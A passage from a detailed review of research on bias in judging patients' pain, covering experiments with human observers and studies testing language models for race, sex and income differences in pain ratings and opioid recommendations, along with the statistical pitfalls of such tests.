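Some experiments avoid comparing different faces by showing everyone the same person. Lindsey Cohen and colleagues in 2014, and Brian Earp and colleagues in 2019, used a video of a gender-neutral-looking five-year-old having a finger pricked for a blood sample. They told some viewers that the child was a boy and others that it was a girl. Cohen's viewers were psychology and nursing students, and Earp's were members of the general public. In both studies, viewers thought the "boy" was in more pain. According to *Pain-related stigma as a social determinant of health*, Cohen's participants also said that girls are more sensitive to pain, so they may have reasoned that a boy who reacts that much must really be hurting.

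Reardon, Earp and colleagues (2021) did not find the same result among medical students. In *Medical Student Assessment of Pediatric Patient Pain*, they showed 499 students the same video. The average rating was 48.7 out of 100 for the "boy" and 46.9 for the "girl", which is not a significant difference. The researchers had planned to detect a difference about twice that size, and had wanted 550 participants. Medical students may be less biased than the public, or the study may have been too small to find a weaker bias.

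Reardon and colleagues also asked the students to rate separately how much pain the child displayed and how much the child felt. The students rated the displayed pain at 68.5 and the felt pain at 47.8, about 21 points lower. Students who had completed a placement in paediatrics rated the felt pain about seven points lower than those who had not, although both groups rated the displayed pain similarly. In Hoffman's experiment, more senior trainees gave higher pain ratings, so medical training does not consistently make people more sceptical.

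Observers may also judge girls' pain less accurately without consistently rating it too low. In *Adult judgments of children's pain and fear during venipuncture*, adults judged the pain of children who were having blood taken. Their answers matched the child's self-report 35% of the time for boys and 26% for girls. Adults both underestimated and overestimated girls' pain more often than boys'. An average could completely hide this kind of error in people or models, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

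There is less evidence about old age. Wandner, Scipio and colleagues (2012), in *The perception of pain in others*, developed questionnaires about how sensitive to pain people expect various groups to be and how willing to report it. Expectations differed by age as well as by race and gender. But someone who holds these general beliefs about groups may still judge an individual patient accurately. *The demographics of pain* comes closer to testing how people rate individuals. In that experiment, 69 people judged fictional characters in eight painful situations. They expected children to feel more pain than adults, but the experiment did not include old people.

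Researchers could apply the boy-and-girl design to old age by giving a model the same description of a patient in pain twice, changing only the age from 40 to 85. A difference in the model's answers would be harder to interpret than in the experiment with the child, because age can affect both the likely injury and the safe dose. The model's pain rating would therefore be more informative than its choice of drug.

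### Misreading the face

The remaining explanation is that observers fail to see pain in some faces. According to research cited in *Learning to Unveil*, emergency departments are less likely to prioritize people whose faces look untrustworthy. A trustworthy appearance also affects whether doctors think an expression of pain is genuine.

Some experiments have found that people see less pain in Black faces or women's faces, and others have found that they see more, according to *How Pain-Related Facial Expressions Are Evaluated* (Dildine, Amir and colleagues, 2023). The paper's own five studies included 965 people in the United States and used computer-generated faces that made identical movements. Each participant saw only Black men, Black women, White men or White women, which made it harder to guess that the research was about race or gender. Across the first four studies combined, neither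 race nor gender reliably changed whether people saw pain or how much they saw.

This counts against a large, general bias in reading faces, but the faces may have been unconvincing. In the fifth study, where participants could choose from a list of emotions, they identified the pain expression as pain only 7% of the time and as anger 70% of the time.

In *Race and gender biases in assessing pain intensity and medication needs*, Liu, Chuang and Wang (2024) used photographs of real people and found a different pattern in China. Their 162 Chinese observers rated the pain of East Asian faces about 1.5 points out of 10 lower than that of Black faces and about 1 point lower than that of White faces. They rated Black and White faces about equally, and men and women equally. The researchers adjusted for how strongly each face expressed pain, but they had photographs of only eight people from each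 racial group, so individual faces could have strongly affected the results.

These observers gave their own group the lowest ratings, whereas Hoffman and colleagues suggested that White trainees sympathize more with their own group. Liu and colleagues propose that Chinese observers expect East Asians to show pain only when it is severe, and so interpret a moderate expression as mild pain or even exaggeration. However, observers' stated beliefs about how the groups experience and report pain did not explain the gap. If biases about pain vary between cultures, a model trained mostly on Chinese text might not show the same pattern as one trained mostly on American text.

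A model that receives only text cannot misread a patient's face. If misreading faces were the only cause of human bias, the model should give equal ratings to two patients with identical written descriptions. Any gap between the ratings must have another cause. In a hospital, though, a nurse or doctor who has already looked at the patient often writes the description. If a nurse misreads a grimace and writes "appears comfortable", a model could treat every patient's notes in the same way and still underestimate that patient's pain.

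## Asking models to rate pain when race and sex are stated

Researchers have tested language models for these biases since 2021, mostly by stating the person's race or sex explicitly. The oldest results are out of date because developers have replaced those models and changed how they train new ones, but the results are still evidence of what a model can absorb from text.

### Offering or refusing an opioid

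*Q-Pain* (Logé, Dadey and colleagues, 2021) provides 55 vignettes for this purpose. They cover sudden and long-lasting pain, each with and without cancer, and pain after an operation. A clinical expert wrote 50 of them so that an opioid would be appropriate whoever the patient was, so refusing one is an error. In the other five, an opioid would be inappropriate, and these served only as examples for the model to read first.

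The researchers gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 each of the 50 cases in eight versions, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Each patient had a typical first name as well as an explicit label, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the label. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to "No" rather than counting yes and no answers, which can reveal a leaning too weak to change the answer.

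GPT-3's probability of refusing pain treatment averaged 26.6% for Black women, the highest of any group, and 24.8% for White men, the lowest. Of the 28 possible comparisons between groups, 13 were significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The gaps were consistent but small. The type of pain mattered more, with average refusal probabilities ranging from 22.4% for chronic cancer pain to 29.1% for acute non-cancer pain. The probability never exceeded 37% for any case, so GPT-3 would have treated everyone if it had always given its most likely answer. If it had instead picked answers in proportion to their probabilities, it would have refused about 18 more Black women than White men for every 1,000 patients in each group.

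GPT-2, in contrast, was most likely to refuse Asian men, and Black men were among the patients it was least likely to refuse. If both models had simply absorbed the same human bias, their results should be more alike. Some of the differences may come from the names, because both models sometimes called the patient by the wrong name, mostly when the name was Asian.

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) reused the cases in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* to test eight newer models, including GPT-4 and two models with extra training on medical text, Palmyra-Med and Meditron. Their overall test found no significant difference between groups, but comparing groups two at a time showed scattered gaps involving Hispanic women. Palmyra-Med was more likely to recommend pain medication to them than to four other groups for chronic cancer pain. Meditron was less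 likely to recommend it to them in three of the five situations, while GPT-4 was more likely to recommend it to them after operations.

Eight models, five situations and 28 pairs of groups make 1,120 comparisons, so some would look significant by chance. But the overall test could also have missed a real gap as small as GPT-3's. It treated the eight groups as separate samples, although they were versions of the same cases, so large differences between cases could hide a small one between groups.

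In November 2026, Young and Matthews gave 14 models the same 50 cases. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Beam, an open model released the month before. No difference between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study, and the few that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients. The commercial models were small and fast, so the result may not hold for the strongest models now available.

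### Myths about bodies and doubts about honesty

A model might treat patients alike in a vignette and still repeat the false beliefs that Hoffman and colleagues found among medical trainees. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four chatbots between May and August 2023 with nine questions about race and medicine: ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The researchers asked each question five times, and physicians judged the answers.

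All four chatbots gave false information about differences in skin thickness between Black and White people, a myth that a quarter of the residents in Hoffman's study also believed. The chatbots did better on pain thresholds. GPT-4 correctly answered every time that there was no difference. Bard also described no difference, but claimed that some Black patients may not report pain because they see it as a sign of weakness. Claude sometimes claimed that there was a biological difference and attributed it to a protein involved in detecting pain.

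All four chatbots rejected the myth that White people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback during training may have corrected the best-known falsehoods and missed others. The wording of the questions may also have mattered, because "Tell me about skin thickness differences" presupposes that differences exist, whereas the researchers asked whether brain size differed. The chatbots were not asked to rate anyone's pain, and a chatbot that repeats a myth in reply to a leading question may not use it when judging a patient.

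Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, came closer to testing judgements of patients. They gave GPT-4 eight vignettes from research on bias among nurses and asked it to rate its agreement with statements about the patient, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They ran each version 25 times. The patient's race or sex significantly changed the ratings for five of the 22 statements.

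One of the five was "This patient is exaggerating their level of pain". GPT-4's average agreement was highest for White men (3.84) and lowest for Black women (2.24), with Black men at 2.76. A model that had learned to distrust Black patients or women would show the reverse pattern. Tuning might have overcorrected the model, teaching it to avoid expressing suspicion of some groups but not of White men.

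However, the correction did not extend to every statement. GPT-4's average agreement that the patient was abusing Percocet, a brand of opioid tablet, was 2.80 for Black men and between 2.20 and 2.36 for women, depending on race. Even 2.80 is slightly on the side of disagreement, and the reported difference was between Black men and women, not between Black men and other men. These results don't fit a single prejudice for or against one group.

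These results may not be stable either. Poulain and colleagues gave the same nurse vignettes to eight models, including GPT-4, and found no significant difference between any two groups. The two teams used different statistical tests, and OpenAI updated GPT-4 several times, so it is hard to tell which result better describes GPT-4.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) repeated Zack's design with three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. In two of the vignettes, the models agreed more strongly with giving pain treatment to men than to women, scoring 4.25 versus 4.12 in one and 3.24 versus 3.07 in the other on a five-point scale. Most hospital records show a sex difference in the same direction. The differences here are less than a fifth of a point, and the researchers could detect them because they collected more than 51,000 answers.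 They single out Qwen for rating women's need for pain medication lower than men's.

### Hoffman's experiment repeated on two models

If false beliefs about biology lead people to underestimate Black patients' pain, the same might be true of models. In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) tested this on 22 March 2024 by giving Hoffman's cases and statements to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They made a "twin" of each of the 222 trainees by telling the model that trainee's age, sex and year of training, and ran the prompts 25 times. They counted a false statement as accepted if the rater judged it at least "possibly true".

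| Rater | Median pain rating (0–10) | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 8 | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 9% |
| Gemini Pro | 6 | 24% |

Pain ratings did not differ significantly by the patient's race or between the three kinds of rater. Gemini Pro accepted significantly more false statements than either GPT-4 or the trainees.

Deb and Rodman also found that the more false statements a rater accepted, the lower the Black patient's odds of a high rating (above 7) were relative to the White patient's. The odds ratio for this interaction between race and false beliefs was 0.09, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.64. If they measured false beliefs as a proportion from 0 to 1, as seems likely, the 0.09 compares a rater who accepts none of the eleven false statements with one who accepts them all. Each additional statement would then lower the Black patient's relative odds by about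 a fifth.

An interaction like this can exist even when there is no average difference between Black and White patients. This happened among Hoffman's trainees, whose opposite tendencies largely cancelled out.

The result is also weak evidence about the models, because it pools their answers with the trainees'. Hoffman had already found the interaction in the trainees, so the trainees alone could produce it in the pooled data even if neither model showed it. Deb and Rodman write that the interaction did not differ between raters, but testing that requires a term combining the patient's race, false beliefs and the type of rater, which their table does not include.

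The table does include a test of whether false beliefs went with higher or lower ratings for Black and White patients combined, in each model compared with the trainees. Even in that test, the margin of error for GPT-4 runs from 0.00 to 1,312.63, which rules out almost nothing. The researchers also plotted the gap between the Black and White patients' ratings for each kind of rater, split by level of false belief. None of those comparisons was significant by itself.

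Treating a model's twins like separate people raises another difficulty. A trainee who accepts many false statements probably holds some of those beliefs from day to day. When GPT-4 accepts more false statements as one twin than as another, the cause may be chance or the way the model imitates a first-year student.

The press release from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where Rodman works, went well beyond the paper's findings. Mitchell (2024), in *All Too Human*, writes that Black patients were "underassessed" for pain "across the board", by humans and AI alike, but the paper reports no significant difference in ratings by race. The paper's discussion also overstates the findings, though less so. It concludes that models underestimate Black patients' pain "in the presence of false beliefs", which the pooled analysis cannot establish for either model.

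### Forty real cases in twelve versions

Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024; a different group from Young and Matthews) used real cases in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*. They took 40 patients with abdominal pain, back pain, headache, or muscle and joint pain from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and removed every reference to race and sex. They then wrote 12 versions of each case, one for each combination of six racial and ethnic groups and two sexes, for a total of 480. GPT-4 and Gemini rated the pain in every version and recommended treatment.

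Neither race nor sex affected the pain ratings, the choice of opioid, its dose or how early it came in the treatment plan. In a Mass General Brigham press release, *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*, the study's two lead authors call the results "reassuring" and suggest that models could help address existing bias in healthcare.

That is more than the study can support, because it could have missed quite large differences. Young and Matthews point out that the researchers did not measure how much the models' answers varied by chance, so nobody knows how small a gap the study could have found. Each model received 80 versions with a Black patient and 80 with a White patient. If a model recommended a strong opioid in about a third of cases, and the analysis ignored the overlap between versions based on the same 40 patients, a rough calculation suggests that the racial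 gap would have to reach about 20 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For men and women, with 240 versions each, the figure is about 12 points, which is larger than the raw gap of seven points between men and women in the German air-ambulance records.

Another limitation of using real notes is that all twelve versions contain the original writer's description of the patient, so the experiment tests only whether the model adds bias of its own.

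According to Mass General Brigham, GPT-4 most often rated pain as "severe" and Gemini most often as "moderate", yet Gemini was more likely to recommend strong opioids. A hospital's choice between the two models could therefore affect every patient's treatment. The abstract says that Gemini was more likely to choose "severe", but the odds ratio it gives, 0.57, indicates the opposite.

These were also ordinary clinical questions. Young and Matthews cite a palliative care test in which experts found bias in a third of GPT-4o's answers to adversarial prompts. Pain management was one of the test's four topics. Such results show that adversarial prompts can elicit biased answers, but they don't show how a model usually answers questions about patients.

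### Equal pain scores, unequal prescriptions

The largest of these experiments covered more than race and sex. For *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,000 vignettes of acute pain, half of them about patients with cancer, and two physicians checked them. Each vignette came in 34 versions. In one, the person was described only as a "patient", and the other 33 added details such as race, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation, alone or in combination. Ten models answered ten questions about every version, producing 3.4 million responses.

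In one question, models rated the patient's pain from 1 to 10. The average scores were almost identical for all groups, including poor and homeless patients, with no significant differences. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models associate hardship with toughness, because every vignette included the patient's own rating and a model could anchor on it, as models did in Young and Matthews's pilot.

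The other questions showed clear differences. The table gives some results for patients without cancer. The risk score combines the model's estimates of addiction, drug-seeking and failure to follow medical advice, and a higher score means greater risk.

| Description | Odds ratio for an opioid, compared with "patient" | Change in risk score from 2.84 for "patient" |
|---|---|---|
| Black and unhoused (homeless) | 1.73 | +1.19 |
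| Unhoused, race not stated | 1.64 | +1.45 |
| White and unhoused | 1.61 | +1.40 |
| Low income | 0.78 | +0.51 |

The models recommended opioids for 41.0% of Black unhoused patients and 37.7% of patients with no description. This difference of about three percentage points is smaller than the odds ratio of 1.73 suggests, since those two percentages alone would give an odds ratio of 1.15.

The higher figure comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between vignettes. Many cases are probably clear-cut, with the language models recommending an opioid to nearly everyone or nearly no one, so the label makes no difference. The label would matter more in borderline cases, and the adjusted odds ratio reflects that better than the overall percentages do. The language models recommended opioids much more often for patients with cancer, and the corresponding figures were 84.8% and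 79.5%.

Omar and colleagues emphasise that Black patients received more opioids, but homelessness seems to have mattered much more than race. White unhoused patients had nearly the same odds as Black unhoused patients. Race made some difference in other comparisons, such as between Black gay or lesbian patients (odds ratio 1.31) and White ones (1.21).

The models' risk estimates do not explain their opioid recommendations. Unhoused patients had the highest risk scores and were recommended opioids more often, while low-income patients also had raised risk scores but were recommended them less often. Omar and colleagues suggest that the models may associate low income with misuse and so withhold opioids, but associate homelessness with a history of opioid use and so prescribe them. The misuse explanation is harder to apply to middle-income patients, who had even lower odds of being recommended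 an opioid (odds ratio 0.72), because there is no obvious stereotype of them as likely to misuse drugs. Perhaps any mention of income makes these models less likely to recommend an opioid.

Nearly two-thirds of the rise in unhoused patients' risk score came from one component, predicted failure to follow medical advice. The models rated these patients' likely compliance at 4.66 out of 10, compared with 7.39 for a patient with no description. Unhoused patients may well find it harder to keep appointments or store medicines, which could justify extra help, but the models did not recommend correspondingly closer follow-up.

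The largest differences concerned the cause of the pain. The models judged that psychological stress was affecting the pain of 84% of Black unhoused patients, 49% of patients with no description and 39% of White patients. Some of this difference may be reasonable because homelessness is stressful, although the cases were conditions such as appendicitis, kidney stones and injuries, with identical symptoms in every version. A doctor who reads that stress is contributing to the pain might take the pain less seriously, even if the pain score is the same for everyone.

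It is unclear whether the extra opioids were good or bad for the patients. Average pain in the vignettes was 6.4 out of 10, and in borderline cases a doctor could reasonably choose either kind of drug. Omar and colleagues worry about overprescribing to people the same models rated as being at high risk of addiction. But if the opioid was the right choice, patients with no description and those with low or middle incomes were undertreated.

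### Why the results seem to conflict

Sorting the results by what each study measured removes much of the apparent disagreement.

| Outcome | Found differences between groups | Found no significant overall difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | | Deb and Rodman; Young and colleagues; Omar and colleagues; Young and Matthews |
| Pain treatment | Logé and colleagues; Omar and colleagues | Poulain and colleagues; Young and colleagues; Young and Matthews |
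| Honesty, risk or stress | Zack and colleagues; Omar and colleagues | Poulain and colleagues |

None of the four studies that asked for pain ratings found a significant difference by race or sex. One likely reason is that the rating depends largely on the case description, which includes an injury or the patient's behaviour and sometimes a number. A vignette usually contains much less evidence about whether a patient is exaggerating or will follow advice, so a model may rely more on associations with the patient's race or sex when judging these. If so, equal pain ratings are weak evidence that a model will treat patients equally in other ways.

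The results also depend on the model, and those for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are weak evidence about current systems. But the model's age can't explain all the variation between studies, because GPT-4 produced significant differences in Zack's study and none in the study by Young and colleagues, published the same year.

The studies also differ in how small a gap they could detect. Omar and colleagues had about 5,000 answers about treatment for each description of a patient without cancer, enough to detect a gap of three percentage points. Young and colleagues had 80 answers per racial group from each model and would almost certainly have missed a gap that size. They also never described a patient as homeless or poor, so they could not have found the largest differences Omar and colleagues report.

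The size and even the direction of a gap depend on the comparison group. Most of the studies compare labelled patients with one another, often with White men as the reference, but Omar and colleagues compare every group with a patient who has no label. In their study, models recommended opioids for 36.2% of low-income patients, 37.7% of unlabelled patients and 35.7% of middle-income patients. Low-income patients were therefore undertreated compared with unlabelled patients, but they received opioid recommendations slightly more often than middle-income patients.

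## Separating bias from random variation in a model's answers

Few of the studies above measured how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question about the same patient, so it is hard to tell whether the small gaps they found are bias or chance. Young and Matthews designed their experiment to address this problem, and it is the most careful test so far of whether models judge pain differently depending on the patient's race or sex.

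Young and Matthews tested 17 models, several under more than one setting, for a total of 24 configurations. They wrote six short cases of acute pain with help from Claude: a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone, a sickle cell crisis, a strained back, a migraine and the day after an appendix operation. All 24 judged these cases, and 17 of the configurations also judged the 50 Q-Pain cases.

Each case had eight versions, in which the patient was a man or a woman and was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. One set used explicit labels and another used names, although pronouns still revealed the patient's sex in the Q-Pain cases. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. For the six new cases they picked a type of painkiller, and for the Q-Pain cases they decided whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. Young and Matthews analysed 58,080 responses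 and compared each of the other seven patients with the White man.

### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the noise floor of a clinical agent, a model that works through a case in several steps. They gave it 16 invented cases, with ten identical runs of each. Two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions on average. Disagreement was 2.2% on whether to send the patient to intensive care and 17.9% on whether to be cautious about prescribing a controlled drug, though the researchers gave the agent no criteria for the latter. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range, so a researcher can't guess a model's noise floor from its size.

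Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision, the expected flip rate is the average of the two patients' noise floors plus the square of the difference between their chances of a yes. Subtracting the average noise floor from the flip rate therefore leaves the square of that difference, so it is wrong to treat the remainder as the bias.

In the earlier worked example, the model gave an opioid to the White patient in 60% of runs and to the Black patient in 50%. The noise floors for the two patients are 48% and 50%, an average of 49%. Adding the square of the difference in their chances of treatment (0.1² = 0.01, or 1%) gives a flip rate of 50%. A ten-point gap in treatment, which is larger than many of the gaps in hospital records, therefore raises the flip rate by only one percentage point.

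The comparison is even less reliable if the researcher measures the noise floor for only one of the patients. Suppose a model gives an opioid to the White patient in 40% of runs and to the Black patient in 30%. The flip rate between the two patients is 46%, which is below the White patient's noise floor of 48% even though the model is biased. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the flips go more often in one direction, as the worked example did with its 30 and 20 pairs.

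Random variation can also look like bias. In a small pilot by the same researchers, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Repeating the original description changed 5 of 24. Without the second count, the first would have looked like evidence of discrimination. An accidental rewording of one prompt may have inflated both counts.

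Some researchers try to remove the randomness instead. At a temperature setting of zero, a model should always pick the most probable next word. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) turns off random word choice so that any change in an answer must come from the changed detail. When Bellibatlu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, three of the four models on their own computer stopped giving different answers to the same prompt. A model they accessed over the internet still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons.

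At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so the test also fails to show how much the probabilities differ between patients. If the chance of an opioid falls from 51% for one patient to 49% for another, the answer changes every time, but a fall from 95% to 60% never changes it, even though a hospital running the model with normal randomness would give the second patient an opioid far less often. Logé and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the model's probabilities directly, which is possible only when the provider makes them available.

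Young and Matthews left the randomness on and used seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices. Answers to two requests with the same seed should therefore differ less than answers to two requests with different seeds. For example, with explicit labels on the six new cases, the model Ministral 3 changed its pain rating in 35% of pairs when the researchers repeated the identical prompt with a new seed, but in only 5% of pairs when they kept the seed and changed the patient's identity.

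Those two figures can't be compared fairly, because the shared seed reduces noise in only one of them. When the researchers changed both the identity and the seed, the rating changed in 35% of pairs, the same as for the identical prompt. Seeds had little or no effect on about half of the configurations that accepted them, including most of those that wrote out their reasoning first.

On the Q-Pain cases, with different seeds throughout, changing the patient's identity changed an answer slightly more often than repeating the prompt did. The median excess was half a percentage point and the largest was 4.2 points. By the formula above, a seven-point gap in a yes-or-no decision would produce an excess of about half a point, so flip rates alone can't rule out a bias as large as those in hospital records. The researchers also had to measure the size and direction of the differences.

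### From one pair of answers to 1,386 comparisons

Suppose a model is run on one Q-Pain case with three different seeds. It rates the White man's pain 8, 7 and 8, and the Black woman's pain 8, 8 and 8. The paired differences (her rating minus his) are 0, +1 and 0, which average +0.33. Young and Matthews computed this average for each of the 50 cases, then averaged the 50 results. They based their main statistics on the 50 cases rather than the 150 pairs, because running one case three times gives little evidence of how the model would judge other cases.

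The largest average difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points, from Beam, which rated Black women's pain higher than White men's when the case stated their race. This is equivalent to rating the Black woman one point higher in 26 of the 150 pairs and the same in the rest. If identity made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 1,400 comparisons.

Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, however, so one result this striking is not very surprising. To correct for this, they sorted the results from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance. The lowest p-value had to be below 0.05 divided by 1,386, or about 0.00004, and the limit rose by the same amount for each result after it. Beam's p-value was about 0.0007, and no result was statistically significant after this correction.

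They also applied a milder correction, which adjusted only for the seven comparisons within each combination of configuration, outcome and type of cue. Six differences remained significant, all on the Q-Pain cases with explicit labels.

| Configuration | Patient | Difference from the White man |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | Black woman | Pain rated 0.17 points higher |
| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | Black woman | Pain rated 0.16 points higher |
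| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Black man | Pain rated 0.15 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Pain rated 0.15 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Opioid offered 10.3 percentage points more often |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black woman | Opioid offered 10.0 percentage points more often |

Chance could explain the number of differences that remain significant after the milder correction. The Q-Pain comparisons form 102 groups of seven, and this correction allows each group up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about five groups could contain one. The six remaining differences come from five groups. But all six favour Black patients, and chance should not favour any particular patient. With explicit labels, Black patients also received higher average pain ratings than White patients in 15 of the 17 configurations,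 typically by 0.03 points.

The 17 configurations are not independent evidence, because some are the same model under different settings and all may have learned from similar text. Even so, some models probably do rate pain very slightly higher when a case says the patient is Black. Young and Matthews suggest that tuning may have taught models to take extra care when a prompt mentions race, but they did not test this. The differences between ratings for women and men had no consistent direction.

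The shift was weaker when only a name suggested the patient's race. Black patients' ratings were then higher in 12 of the 17 configurations, by at most 0.08 points. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in decisions about people from different demographic groups, where most models favoured the groups less when the prompt used names than when it used labels. Young and Matthews had predicted instead that names would reveal a bias against Black and Hispanic patients that labels had concealed.

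Looking for the largest gap among several groups creates a similar problem. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of models' hiring, lending and triage decisions, warns against comparing the spread across many groups with the difference between two. If eight patients' average ratings differ only by chance, the gap between the highest and lowest is typically about two and a half times the gap between two patients chosen in advance.

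### Small enough to count as none

In an equivalence test, researchers first set a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then calculate a range of plausible values for the true difference, and the result passes only if the whole range lies inside the margin.

Young and Matthews first chose a margin of one point in either direction, half the change that chronic pain researchers consider important to a patient. All 574 differences in pain ratings fell within it. This margin is too wide for detecting bias, as the researchers partly acknowledge. In Hoffman's experiment, medical trainees with many false beliefs rated a Black patient's pain about half a point lower, a gap that would count as no difference under a one-point margin.

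The study's tighter margins are more informative. All 238 differences in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases passed at a margin of half a point, and 237 passed at a quarter of a point. The most extreme plausible value for any difference was 0.253 points. This rules out a bias like the one Hoffman found in those trainees, at least for these models and cases. It also nearly rules out a bias against women as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found in people who watched videos of shoulder pain, which would be 0.2 to 0.3 points on this scale.

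Beam's gap of 0.17 points passes the half-point test, even though the uncorrected result is clearly different from zero. A very large study can find many gaps that are small but clearly different from zero. Liu and colleagues found a difference of 0.13 points between men and women in Chinese models, which was highly significant mainly because they collected so many answers.

The results for opioids are much less certain. With a margin of ten percentage points, nine of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid failed the equivalence test, as did 16 of the 238 differences in how often they chose the high dose. With a margin of five points, the failures rose to 68 for offering an opioid and 120 for choosing the high dose. On the six new cases, the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 points in the first four models Young and Matthews tested. Even the ten-point margin is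 wide compared with real gaps between patients, such as the seven-point gap between men and women in the German air-ambulance records.

The Q-Pain cases may also be too clear-cut to reveal bias in treatment. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for a difference.

Young and Matthews also report the smallest difference that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting. This is 2.80 × s/√n, where n is the number of cases and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, a measure of how much they vary from case to case. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of reaching it.

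For gpt-oss 120B at low reasoning effort, s is about 0.33 points on the pain scale. With 50 cases, the smallest detectable difference is 2.80 × 0.33/√50, or about 0.13 points. Because of the square root, detecting a difference half that size would take 200 cases. *AgentFairBench* describes a small, consistent difference between groups that became visible only after the researchers doubled their data.

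For the decision to offer an opioid in the Q-Pain cases, the smallest detectable difference was as high as 8.7 percentage points. But a very low figure can be misleading. For each of the six new cases, Llama 3.2 gave the same pain rating regardless of the patient's identity or the seed. Its paired differences were all zero, so the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of zero, which makes the test look perfectly sensitive. A model that rates a kidney stone the same every time may still show bias in a less familiar case.

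### Copying the patient's score

In their pilot, Young and Matthews included a line such as "Rates pain 9/10" in each case. Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 returned that number in every response, Gemma 3 in 83% and Ministral 3 in 61%. Three of the four models showed no difference between patients, and the largest difference for the fourth was 0.07 points. On their own, these results would have made the models look almost perfectly fair.

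Copying a patient's own pain score is desirable in one respect, because a model that treated Black patients' reports as less reliable might have lowered their scores, and these models did not. But a model that copies a score has not assessed the patient's pain, so its answer doesn't show how it would judge a patient who had not given one. The main cases left the scores out for this reason.

This kind of copying could have hidden a gap between groups in the pain ratings that Omar and colleagues collected, because their vignettes also stated the patient's score. Suppose a model underestimates one group's pain by half a point whenever it makes its own assessment. If it copied the score in 61% of responses, the average gap would shrink to 0.2 points. At 83% it would be less than 0.1, and at 100% there would be no gap.

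The models in the study by Young, Enichen and colleagues rated pain in words, so they could not copy a numerical score directly from a hospital note, but the score could still have guided their answers. The wording of a case can have a similar effect. One example case from Logé and colleagues describes a patient who "endorses severe pain". In the Q-Pain cases, differences between the cases accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in a model's pain ratings, so the patient's identity could explain little of it.

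### The trouble with Greg Baker

When Young and Matthews identified the patients in their six cases only by name, Gemma 3 rated the White man's pain 0.03 to 0.12 points lower than each of the other seven patients' pain. The difference between the Hispanic woman and the White man had an uncorrected p-value of 0.015. The model appeared to have a mild bias against White men.

The researchers had given each identity two names, and Gemma 3 rated the two White men differently. It gave Todd Walsh an average of 7.77 and Greg Baker 7.67, the lowest average of all 16 names. The other patients' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on average, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

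Each name's average comes from 30 responses, so three responses that were one point lower could account for the difference between the two men. That difference may be due to chance or to something other than race that the model associates with the name. If the study had used Greg Baker as its only White man, every other group would have appeared to receive higher ratings. The researchers would still have had a warning in this case, because correcting for seven comparisons raised the p-value for Hispanic women to 0.10. A larger study with only one name could have produced a significant result that researchers mistook for racial bias.

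Other ways of indicating a person's identity can change the result even more. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave clear results in opposite directions. Relying on a single cue would have given a different direction of racial bias from the majority of cues 32% of the time. Dialect caused this disagreement most often, and names rarely did.

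Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess each user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 9% to 36% of the time when it gave a typically Black name, depending on the list of names. A model that gives Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington the same pain rating may therefore be treating Black and White patients equally, or it may not have connected the names with race. This may be another reason Young and Matthews found a weaker shift with names than with labels.

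A model's guess about a user's race is an imperfect guide to what influences its advice. One of the three models, OLMo 2, never identified a user as Black from African American dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. The wording itself may have affected the answers without any judgement about race.

### Larger gaps between models than between patients

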